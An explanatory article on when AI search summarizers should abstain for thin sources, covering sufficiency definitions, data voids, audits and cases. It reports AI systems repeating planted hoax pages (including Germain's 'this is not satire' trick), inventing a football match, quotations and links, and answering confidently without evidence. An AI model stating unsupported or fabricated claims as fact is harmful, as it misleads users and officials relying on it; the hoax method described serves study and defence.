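# When automated summarizers should refuse because their sources are too thin

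## What makes a source base too thin to summarize?

An automated summarizer is an AI system that writes one text from several documents, such as news articles, web search results or research papers. The most widely used is probably AI Overviews, the generated text that Google places above many of its search results. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) reports that it has more than a billion users.

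A summarizer's source base is the set of documents it has when it writes. Some source bases cannot support a summary, but language models often write one anyway. The alternative is to abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence is too weak. Any rule for abstaining must define "too weak", and source bases can be too weak in very different ways. An empty set of search results is much easier to recognise than ten pages that all repeat one mistake.

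### How a summarizer works

Most summarizers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a four-step process in which a system fetches documents and a language model then writes from them.

1. The user enters a query, and the system may turn it into several. Google, in its guidance for website owners, calls this query fan-out. For a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model might also search for the best herbicides, for ways to remove weeds without chemicals and for ways to prevent them.
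2. The system searches an index for pages that match the queries. This is retrieval.
3. It ranks the pages by how relevant and reliable they appear, keeps the top few, and often keeps only the passage of each page that lies closest to the question.
4. A language model receives the question and the passages and writes the text.

The model also uses what it learned in training, which researchers call parametric knowledge. It draws on this knowledge in the first step, when it generates extra searches, and much more when it writes the summary. Without it, the model could not parse a sentence or connect one fact with another. But parametric knowledge can also supply facts that none of the passages contains, and on the screen a sentence with such a fact looks just like one based on a source. Google's *AI Overviews*, a company blog post of May 2024, says the product is built to show only information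 backed up by top web results. That is a design aim, which the four steps alone do not guarantee.

A source base can also be thin when the web is not, because information can get lost before the writing step. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of disagreement among search results, gives the query "When did Toyota first come?" The short snippets on the results page offered 1933, 1937 and 1955, which seem to conflict. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different things, such as separate company divisions and the first car releases. In *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an automatic rater judged that the supplied text was not enough to answer 55.4% of the questions in Musique, a test set that requires a system to combine two to four facts per question.

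### Lack of evidence and harmful requests

Declining for lack of evidence differs from turning down a dangerous request, which is what people usually mean when they say a chatbot refused. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, separates three grounds for declining: the query has no good answer as it stands, the model does not know enough, or an answer would conflict with human values such as safety and privacy.

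The survey expresses this with three scores between 0 and 1. For a query *x* and a draft response *y*, *a(x)* measures how answerable the query is, *c(x, y)* how confident the model is in its response, and *h* how well the query and response accord with human values. The refusal function *r(x, y)* equals 1 (a full refusal) if any score is 0, and 0 (a full answer) only if all three are 1. Otherwise, the designer chooses a function *M* to combine the scores, and the result is partial abstention, such as an answer with an admission of doubt.

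Thin sources lower *a(x)*, whereas a request for help with a crime lowers *h*. Wen and colleagues list insufficient context, irrelevant context and conflicts of knowledge among the reasons a query may be unanswerable. Better documents can resolve a refusal based on thin evidence, but they cannot make a criminal request acceptable. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a test of how models handle defective sources, similarly separates selective refusal, which responds to flaws in the supplied information, from compliance refusal. The two may be less distinct inside the models. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) found that in small open models all three grounds for refusal share an internal component, and that pushing a model towards one kind of refusal also affected the others.

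### What counts as enough

Joren and colleagues offer the most exact definition of a good enough source base. A question *Q*, paired with a context *C* (the fetched text), has sufficient context if and only if there is an answer *A′* that is plausible for *Q* given the information in *C*. "Plausible" means that *A′* could be an answer to the question. If the question concerns a birthplace, for example, *A′* should be a location. This definition can be applied without knowing the right answer, unlike entailment, an older test that takes a particular answer as an input and checks whether the text supports it.

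In their example, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context is "Ali lives in Paris". This context is insufficient because he could live in Paris, Texas, although most people would answer France. The context becomes sufficient with a second fact, that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. No train runs from Texas to France, so the two facts together make it almost certain that he lives in France.

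The example also shows that the formal wording is rather loose. France is surely a plausible answer on the first sentence alone, so a literal reading would count that sentence as sufficient. Joren and colleagues address this separately by requiring a context that permits several plausible answers to contain enough information to tell them apart. They also describe sufficient context as everything necessary for a "definitive" answer, which is a stricter standard than "plausible". The solution also depends on knowledge that neither sentence contains, namely that Marseille is in France and that trains do not cross the Atlantic, so the context is sufficient only for a reader or a model with ordinary background knowledge. If a question calls for specialised knowledge that the context lacks, Joren and colleagues count the context as insufficient.

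The definition allows a model to chain facts together in up to four steps, but not to guess at the links. For example, the birthplace of Bob's mother doesn't establish where Bob was born. It would be enough if the text also said that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. A question can be ambiguous if the context resolves the ambiguity. If a text says that one Mia, from New York, plays basketball and another, from California, plays volleyball, it has enough information to answer what sport Mia plays, whichever Mia the user meant.

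Search engines rank pages largely by relevance, but a relevant page may not contain the answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate this with a question about which famous laboratory housed the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. One text answers that the room was at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Another explains that a 404 error means that a server cannot find a page, and lists the usual causes. A search engine is likely to rank this explanation highly, although it doesn't contain the answer. A relevant page can also mislead. Among the results for a question about when the Titanic set sail, Cattan and colleagues found a page with the date 11 April 1912, which is when the ship anchored off Queenstown in Ireland, one day after it left Southampton.

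A system can also score relevance page by page, which does not work for sufficiency. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) treats sufficiency as a property of the whole set of passages. In Bob's case, neither the passage that identifies his mother nor the passage about Alice's children answers the question alone. Two passages may also each look convincing but contradict each other. A system that scores passages separately will not detect the missing link or the contradiction.

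Sufficiency does not guarantee truth either. The definition requires an answer that the text supports, and a false text can support a false answer. Cattan and colleagues found a page that gives 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*. The season began on 4 April and ended on 30 May. If a system had fetched only the mistaken page, its context would have been sufficient but its answer wrong. The text about CERN has the same weakness, because the room 404 story is a popular legend, which Robert Cailliau, who helped to develop the web at CERN, has denied.

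### The kinds of thinness

In an invented case, somebody asks a news summarizer on 10 May when the Tarn Bridge, closed since the winter, will reopen. To keep the different problems apart, the table lists seven source bases the system might have and applies the test of Joren and colleagues to each.

| Kind of thinness | What the summarizer has in hand | Sufficient context? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | No fetched page mentions the bridge. | No |
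| On topic but silent | Four articles describe the crack that closed the bridge. None gives a reopening date. | No |
| A single source | One local newspaper gives 2 June, without naming an official or a document. | Yes |
| Many copies of one source | Nine websites give 2 June. All nine reprint the newspaper's article. | Yes |
| Weak or planted sources | A new website gives "not before October". The ferry company that carries the diverted traffic owns it. | Yes |
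| Out-of-date sources | A council notice from January gives 2 June. The council moved the date in April, and the search missed the second notice. | Yes |
| Unresolved conflict | The council's website gives 2 June and the builder's gives 14 July. Both pages date from the same day. | No |

A sufficiency test thus catches fewer than half of these cases. The single newspaper, the nine reprints, the ferry company's website and the January notice all give a definite answer, which may be wrong. To catch them, a system needs information on who published each source, when, and where the publisher got the claim.

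Sources can fail to answer a question in several ways. Muhamed and colleagues built their test by taking questions that a model could answer and damaging them in controlled ways. The simplest way is to leave out the one necessary fact, such as the name of a chief executive. In other cases the sources contain facts at the wrong level of detail, such as the salaries of two residents when the question is about the average income in a city. A question may also rest on a false premise, such as one about the "Mars division" of a company that has none, or require a judgement that facts cannot settle, such as which of two paintings is more beautiful when the text gives only their dimensions. In these cases the summarizer may have plenty of accurate text, but the text doesn't fit the question.

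A summary based on a single source is risky because nothing else in the source base would expose an error. This is true even when the source is a good one, as a council's own notice may be the best evidence of when it plans to open a bridge. Copies hide this weakness, because a system that counts pages counts nine copies of one claim as nine confirmations. The copying can also be deliberate. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes how a false narrative spreads through fringe outlets until it saturates them, after which AI systems that summarize the open web reinforce it.

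A stale source is easier to detect when the set also includes a newer page. Cattan and colleagues found pages that gave the number of countries that have recognised same-sex marriage as 35, 37 and 38. A system can compare the dates of such pages and prefer the latest. If the search returns only the oldest page, the system has no conflicting figure to signal that the page may be out of date.

Researchers disagree about whether conflicting sources are too thin to summarize. Joren and colleagues class contradictory context as insufficient, and Wen and colleagues list knowledge conflicts among the situations in which a system should abstain. Cattan and colleagues are more permissive. They sort the relations between sources into five types and assign each a response, none of which is a refusal. In their scheme, the system should answer directly when sources agree, and combine their answers when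 they differ but can all be right, as when public transport is faster than driving in some cities but not others. It should describe the debate neutrally when opinions or research findings clash, prefer recent pages to outdated ones, and disregard pages that are likely to be false.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The sources on the Tarn Bridge do not support giving 2 June as the reopening date, but they do support saying that the council and the builder have published different dates. A summary often does not need to settle such a conflict. The permissive approach does, however, require the system to recognise the type of conflict, which remains difficult. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, ran current models on 406 of the 458 queries that Cattan and colleagues had collected. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate,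 chose the right type for 70.0% of them. Only four of the 406 queries involved misinformation, so this result is little evidence of how well models recognise conflicts caused by false pages.

### Data voids

Sources on subjects that hardly anyone writes about tend to be thin in several ways at once. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" for this situation. *Data Voids*, the 2018 report by Golebiewski and danah boyd that introduced the concept, applies it to search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". In *Making Sense of Data Voids* (Data & Society, 2024), boyd traces the idea back to 2016, when conspiracy theorists and supplement sellers were capturing search terms that few other people used. Search engines at that time, boyd recalls, never displayed a message saying that there was too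 little information, because their designers had built them to return something.

The 2018 report gives an example of a quiet void and one of a sudden void. For Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people, Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page was mostly entries that weather and directory services generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone with modest skills could have placed a page among them. Sutherland Springs, also in Texas, was just as obscure until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people who wanted to blame the left had used Twitter and Reddit to tie the town's name to "Antifa". *Newsweek* then ran a headline that attributed the Antifa claim to far-right media, but search pages cut the headline off before the attribution.

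Voids like the Sutherland Springs one close once reporters cover the event. A summarizer that should refuse a query at noon may have enough sources to summarize the next morning, so a judgement that sources are too thin needs a time stamp. Other voids open slowly. The fuller edition of Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* adds, among other types, outdated terms, which people keep searching for after serious writers have stopped using them.

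Google prefers the term "information gap" to "data void", and used both in a 2024 blog post explaining an AI Overview on the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost nobody had searched for this before, and hardly any website discussed it seriously. A maker of geological software had republished a satirical article about it on its own website, and the summarizer found that page and linked to it. The software maker's website made the satire look more credible, and the page was sufficient context in the formal sense because it contained an answer to the question.

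In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found evidence that data voids matter for chatbots too. They gave four chatbots 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked false claims and collected 416 responses. Only 21 responses supported the false claim, and 34 cited the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. Nearly all of the 34 came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than "grooming", the theory that Russian actors flood the web to influence the models. The sample is small, and almost all of the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot. The two explanations also overlap, because someone who fills a neglected subject with false pages is exploiting a data void.

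### Why a summary differs from a short answer

The definition of sufficient context covers one question and one body of text. That suits a short answer, which usually makes a single claim, but a summary makes many, and the sources may support only some of them. Qiu and colleagues write the claims in an answer *a* as *C(a) = {c₁, …, cₘ}*, with *m* = 1 for a typical short answer and *m* > 1 for a longer text. For longer texts, a checker has to verify every claim, check whether the sources cover the claims that matter, and look for contradictions between claims. Their experiments deal only with short answers, so this approach is still a proposal for summaries.

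A summarizer can therefore refuse to write a single sentence, a section or the whole summary. Suppose it has the four articles about the crack in the Tarn Bridge. They support sentences on when the bridge closed, the cause and the diversion, but not on when it will reopen. The system can leave out the reopening date or, more usefully, write that none of the four articles includes one. If the user wants a longer briefing with a section on the cost of repairs, and the articles contain no figures, the refusal covers that whole section. If the user asks only when the bridge will reopen, the three supported sentences don't answer the question, and there is a good case for declining altogether. Query fan-out makes such cases more common. In the weedy lawn example, the sources may have plenty on herbicides but little on removing weeds without chemicals.

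The definition is harder to apply to open-ended requests such as "Summarize the news about the Tarn Bridge", because someone must first decide which questions the summary has to answer. Checking each sentence for support doesn't settle that, since almost any source base supports some sentence, and a system could always pass by writing fewer of them. Those omissions could also mislead readers. If the summarizer has both the council's date and the builder's later one but mentions only the council's plan to reopen on 2 June, every sentence is supported, but the date seems more settled than it is.

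## What has happened when summarizers went ahead anyway?

When a summarizer gives a wrong answer, outsiders can rarely see which documents it fetched. Hoaxes are an exception, because a person who publishes an invented claim on one website knows that it has a single source and can watch which systems repeat it. Lily Ray, a search-ranking consultant, and Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, each tried this in early 2026.

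### One page and one false claim

In *The AI Slop Loop*, Ray describes publishing an AI-written article in January about a new Google "core update", a broad change to the way Google ranks websites, that had never taken place. The article said Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours AI Overviews was presenting the update as real, although Ray's blog was the only source. When Ray asked about the pizza, the AI Overview repeated the detail and connected it to Google's real trouble with pizza-related searches in 2024, which made the false claim more convincing.

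ChatGPT repeated the story too, but added that the announcement did not match Google's formal communications. A system can only write that caveat if it compares the blog with the place where Google normally announces its updates. By the time Ray deleted the article, news feeds and scrapers (programs that copy web pages automatically) had begun to spread copies of this single source.

Ray's blog has a strong reputation among search specialists, which might explain why the systems relied on it. Germain's test helps check that explanation because his website had very few visitors. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, published by the BBC in February 2026, he describes spending 20 minutes writing a page called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". The page claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was a popular hobby among technology reporters and based its ranking on the 2026 South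 Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which does not exist. Germain ranked himself first, above some invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to be listed.

Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked about hot-dog-eating journalists. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was not. Some answers mentioned that the page might be a joke, so Germain added the words "this is not satire" to it, and for a while the systems seemed to treat the ranking more seriously. If so, they were relying on the page's own text to judge whether it was serious. Germain then invented a list of the best hula-hooping traffic police, and chatbots repeated that as well.

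Both hoaxes combine a single source with a planted one in a data void, and both pages count as sufficient context.

The two tests are small and do not show how often this happens to ordinary users. Google told the BBC that hardly anyone would search for such a thing, and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in data voids. But Germain also reviewed dozens of examples in which people had used the method to promote businesses or spread misinformation, including on serious subjects such as health and personal finance. A company that wants to plant a claim can choose a narrow question that its customers do ask.

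### Errors without a hoaxer

A summarizer can be misled without anyone intending to deceive it. In autumn 2025 Ray asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the latest news about search optimisation. It described a "Perspective" core update that Google had supposedly released in September. Perplexity cited two AI-written articles on marketing agencies' blogs, and both were wrong. Ray's working theory is that one AI-written article contained an invented detail, automated websites copied it, and the copies then looked like confirmation. If so, the source base was thin despite the two citations, because it consisted of copies of one source.

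Months later, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were still describing how the false update had changed search rankings. Ray noticed that a model often seemed to recognise the error once she questioned it further. So at least some of the information needed to doubt the story was available when the model wrote its first answer.

A harmless page can have the same effect. In December 2024, after a journalist complained about Google's result for "encanto 2", the software developer Simon Willison tried the search himself. His collection of blog posts, *36 posts tagged "hallucinations"*, records that the AI Overview described a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*, with a plot, two directors and a "scheduled" release date of 25 August 2024, which had already passed. No such film existed. The details came from Idea Wiki, which describes itself as a website where fans post ideas for films they would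 like to see.

Some readers objected when Willison called the *Encanto* summary a hallucination, because the model had accurately summarized the page that Google's system supplied. Willison accepted the point about the model and blamed the system as a whole, which should account for searches for sequels that do not exist. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, argues that the word should cover only things a model makes up from nothing. The broader use works better for judging a product, since the user receives a false statement either way. But Caulfield's distinction matters for fixing the problem, because a check that compares each sentence with the fetched pages would have passed this summary.

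### A football match that never took place

The best-documented case with serious consequences involves West Midlands Police, an English force. It was preparing for a match on 6 November 2025 between Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force advised a Safety Advisory Group, which helps Birmingham City Council decide on the conditions for such events. On 16 October the group decided that Maccabi's supporters should receive no tickets. After strong public criticism, its chair asked the police for a written report on the evidence, to be considered at another meeting on 24 October.

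That report listed a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in the United Kingdom, but no such match took place. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the Home Secretary, Chief Inspector of Constabulary Sir Andy Cooke (2026) traces the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot. One person his inspectors interviewed called it "an AI hallucination".

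The force took some time to admit this. According to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee on 1 December that the claim about the match had come from "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search was responsible. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that the claim came from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct himself. The committee accepts that nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence, and has seen material suggesting that the use of the tool was unauthorised.

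It is less clear what Copilot had fetched. If the interviewee's word "hallucination" is accurate in the narrow sense, the search found nothing about the match and the model invented it. The Independent's *Police chief blames AI for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (2026) reports instead that the AI search found social media posts about the match, which would make it a case of weak sources. The official accounts do not confirm the posts. Either way, a simple check would have been to look for the fixture lists, results and newspaper reports that a match between two professional clubs in a European competition leaves behind. If all of those are missing, the match most likely never took place.

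The invented match did not cause the ban, because the written report came eight days after the decision. It could still have mattered, because the chair had said that the group would rely on the report as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". AI may also have had an influence earlier, through a letter that a senior officer sent the chair on 10 October about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before. The Home Affairs Committee attributes some of the letter's questionable information to an AI search. The letter claimed, for instance, that people had been thrown into the river, and the later report blamed Maccabi fans for this. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

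The Dutch authorities had published detailed accounts of what happened in Amsterdam, and the force had reviewed several of them, so thin sources are a poor excuse for getting it wrong. Cooke blames confirmation bias among the officers, and the committee found that they had failed to do even basic checks on what they received. Some of the errors had nothing to do with a summarizer. Guildford admitted, for example, that the figure of 5,000 Dutch officers was a "professional assumption". In August 2026 the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. A refusal from Copilot would have kept one false match out of the report, but the report's other faults would have remained.

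### A summary printed as a quotation

In May 2026 Willison reproduced an editors' note from *The New York Times*. The newspaper had quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as making a remark about politicians who switch sides that he had not made. An AI tool had summarized his views on Canadian politics and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter had not checked it. The corrected article quotes a speech Poilievre gave in April, in which, the editors noted, he did not call such politicians turncoats.

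This case resembles the four articles about the Tarn Bridge that never mention a reopening date. Sources can support a summary of a politician's opinions without containing the words that the summarizer puts in quotation marks. The editors did not identify the tool or describe its sources, so it may instead have been given the speech and misquoted it. Either way, the tool could have left out the quotation and kept the summary.

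The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested four AI assistants for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025). Of the 1,053 answers that included direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the accuracy of those quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted the least.

In one example, about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed one statement to the Unite union and another to the city council, but neither appears in the sources it cited. It also misquoted the union's leader, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", although in that case its source contained the real quotation.

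### Refusals became rare

Several organisations have measured how often AI systems mislead people about the news, which can't be worked out from single cases. Some of them also counted refusals.

The EBU's study is among the largest. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 core questions, drawn from real audience questions, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The models tested are now well over a year old. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, against 30% to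 37% for the other three.

Across all 3,113 questions, including any that broadcasters added, the assistants refused 17, or 0.5%. In an earlier round, which the BBC ran alone in December 2024, the refusal rate was 3%. The EBU concludes that assistants have become more willing to answer, whether or not they can answer well.

The 45% is not the share of questions that the assistants should have refused, because the EBU counts a missing link to a source as a significant issue, and a system can fix that by adding the link. Between the BBC's two rounds, refusals fell from 13 to one, and the share of answers with significant issues also fell, from 51% to 37%. Gemini accounted for 12 of the 13 early refusals. In the second round it refused nothing, and its rate of significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the two rounds used different questions and different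 versions of the products, but it suggests that fewer refusals don't necessarily mean worse answers.

The journalists objected to the tone of the answers as much as to the lack of refusals. One BBC evaluator complained that Gemini failed to say "we don't know" and offered explanations where a good journalist would have described the limits of the evidence. Ukraine's broadcaster Suspilne observed that once an assistant makes a mistake, it keeps building on it.

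The strangest example involves Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, two American astronauts who spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft had malfunctioned. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied in Finnish that none had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. It gave the Portuguese broadcaster a very similar answer, with no sources. Gemini had apparently concluded that the event had not happened because it had no evidence of it. Saying that it had found nothing would have been far less misleading.

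NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and tracks false claims, has connected refusals and errors more directly. It regularly gives the leading chatbots prompts based on falsehoods in the news. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reproduces the results for August 2024 and August 2025. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two, assuming that every reply repeated the falsehood, declined to answer or avoided the error.

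| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of prompts answered | 26% | 35% |

NewsGuard regards the disappearance of refusals as a key reason for the rise in false claims. *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) quotes its conclusion that "eschewing caution has had a real cost". The table supports this, but it also shows that users received more good answers, up from 51% to 65%. If nothing else had changed, the 31 prompts in every hundred that chatbots used to decline would have produced 14 good answers and 17 false ones. Users who can easily check an answer might accept that exchange, but it is a bad one for those who can't.

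Second, the loss of refusals cannot explain the whole increase unless the declined prompts were harder than the rest. If chatbots had handled them as well as the others, the false-claim rate would have risen only to 26%. The declined prompts may well have been harder, but chatbots had also started to search the web for current events between the two audits. NewsGuard found that this brought in unreliable websites, including Russian propaganda sites with names that resemble those of old newspapers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from the same audit that Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network directly in March 2025. It then began to cite the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK, which shows that blocking a website does little if the system still accepts the same publisher elsewhere.

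NewsGuard has also changed how it counts refusals, which makes its headline figures difficult to compare. In a June 2024 audit, it grouped 144 refusals with 245 debunks as replies free of misinformation. By August 2026, it counted refusals as failures. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, chiefly because the Chinese systems often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. There is good reason to mark down these refusals, which have nothing to do with thin evidence. But the same rule would also penalise a chatbot for declining because it had found only one dubious website.

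### Thin sources and misread sources

A summarizer can give a wrong answer because its sources are poor or because it misread good ones. When the sources are thin, it needs to search better or refuse, but refusing when the sources are good would deprive the user of an answer they contain. Most audits score only the finished answer, so they don't distinguish between the two causes.

The EBU's examples include both kinds. When a BBC journalist asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006, and that date alone should have ruled out the present tense. Gemini, on the other hand, told the Lithuanian broadcaster that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to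 act against fentanyl trafficking. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope, even though it had the information it needed to answer correctly and stated in the same reply that he had died on 21 April.

The EBU acknowledges both causes but does not count them separately, though its figures for individual questions offer a rough clue. Excluding sourcing problems, the rate of answers with significant issues was highest for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war (48%) and for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake (47%). It was lowest for how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup (9%). The earthquake result fits the idea of thin or stale sources, since the toll kept changing and assistants combined articles from different days, but the trade war result does not, because few subjects received more coverage that spring. The trade war question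 was difficult because there was so much detail and events moved quickly.

The study's design may have left the assistants with less source material for some questions. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, for example "Use DW sources where possible" for Germany's Deutsche Welle. If a small broadcaster had published little on a foreign story, an assistant that followed this request closely would have had less material than it would for an ordinary user's question.

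*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes a test of eight AI search tools by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. They took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied a passage from each article. They gave every passage to each tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. To keep the availability of sources roughly constant, they used only passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

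So the evidence existed and was easy to find. A tool that failed to find it either searched poorly or had no access, since some of the publishers blocked AI companies' web crawlers. It should then have declined to answer, but the tools were generally bad at this. They gave wrong or speculative answers and sometimes invented links. The paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones, which suggests that more capable products aren't necessarily more cautious. The task is artificial, since few people use a search tool to identify an anonymous paragraph, but each query has one correct answer, which leaves little room to argue about when a tool should have declined to answer.

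Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a more recent audit, in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or the choice of sources. Serious errors had not disappeared by May 2026. But because the 90% figure combines accuracy with bias and source selection, designers cannot use it to work out how many of those answers rested on too little evidence.

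### The tests of August 2026

Two tests from August 2026 come somewhat closer to measuring the effect of thin sources, and the results of one are mostly good for chatbots. The American public broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one along the lines of "did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to the main search engines. A reply counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion.

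On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot and AI Overviews rejected the premise. ChatGPT handled one question with thin sources particularly well. The researchers asked how many people had signed a petition in Taiwan for the president's resignation. ChatGPT didn't refuse to answer, but said the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

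The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. As a group, the summaries failed to challenge falsehoods more often than ordinary search results did, while the chatbots failed less often. However, NPR set a low bar for ordinary results. A page of links passed if at least one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood, even though the user might never click on it.

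In NPR's test, Bing produced summaries for fewer than half of the queries, while Google produced them for all but three. Most of the summaries Bing did produce were still wrong. The test does not show why Bing withheld the others, but whatever rule it used did not single out the questions it could answer well. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating summaries for them.

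Google disputed the method, arguing that the queries were rare and that many of the supposed failures had given users helpful context and links. The first point is reasonable, since 30 questions about state propaganda are weak evidence about typical searches. The second is less persuasive given NPR's own example from Meta AI, which was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. Its answer attributed the claim to a report in the respected magazine *Le Point*, but the magazine had never published one. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. The answer mentioned that Meta AI could find no official confirmation, but only after this attribution, in the sixth paragraph and again at the end.

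NPR also reports on a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich. Wack found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. This agrees with what Alyukov and colleagues found about the Pravda network. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

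Chatbots can still repeat a false claim after a fact-checker has corrected it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, both before and after it had written about them. Several models gave misinformation both times. A data void may have caused the early failures. But once Full Fact had published, at least one reliable source existed, so a chatbot that still repeated the claim had either failed to fetch the fact check or given it too little weight.

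## Why do language models fill gaps instead of stopping?

In a controlled experiment, unlike in most audits, researchers choose the documents, so they know what is missing and can count how often a model writes an answer anyway.

### Summaries of a missing topic

*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to everyday summarizing. It used 500 news articles and 500 conversations, such as medical appointments and sales calls. GPT-4o had written them all from lists of facts, so the researchers could look up what each one contained. A model received two to ten documents on one theme, such as the shoe retailer Foot Locker, and had to list all the information in them on a narrower subtopic.

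For 250 of these tasks, Belem and colleagues substituted a subtopic that fit the theme but that none of the documents discussed. The prompt told the models to write only "No insights found" in such cases. Llama 3.1 70B followed this instruction most often, in 71% of the news tasks. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway in up to 44% of cases, and GPT-3.5-turbo did so in 79% of the conversation tasks. Models also declined less often as the number of documents grew, even though the extra documents didn't discuss the subtopic either.

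These summaries may contain fewer invented facts than readers would expect. Belem and colleagues inspected more than 700 bullet points by hand, all from ordinary tasks in which the documents did cover the subtopic. In the news tasks, outright fabrications made up no more than 9% of any model's errors. Most errors were points that restated the subtopic, were too general to be useful, or belonged to a different subtopic. A smaller group distorted a detail, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim.

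The inspection did not include the summaries of missing topics. If the same pattern holds there, a typical gap-filling summary is vague or irrelevant, and a checker that compares each sentence with the documents would pass much of it. The five models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with current models.

### Documents can lower or raise abstention

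Joren and colleagues found that fetching documents can make a model less likely to decline a question. They asked models the same questions with and without documents and counted how often each declined. With documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. They suggest that having any context makes a model more confident, whether or not the context contains the answer.

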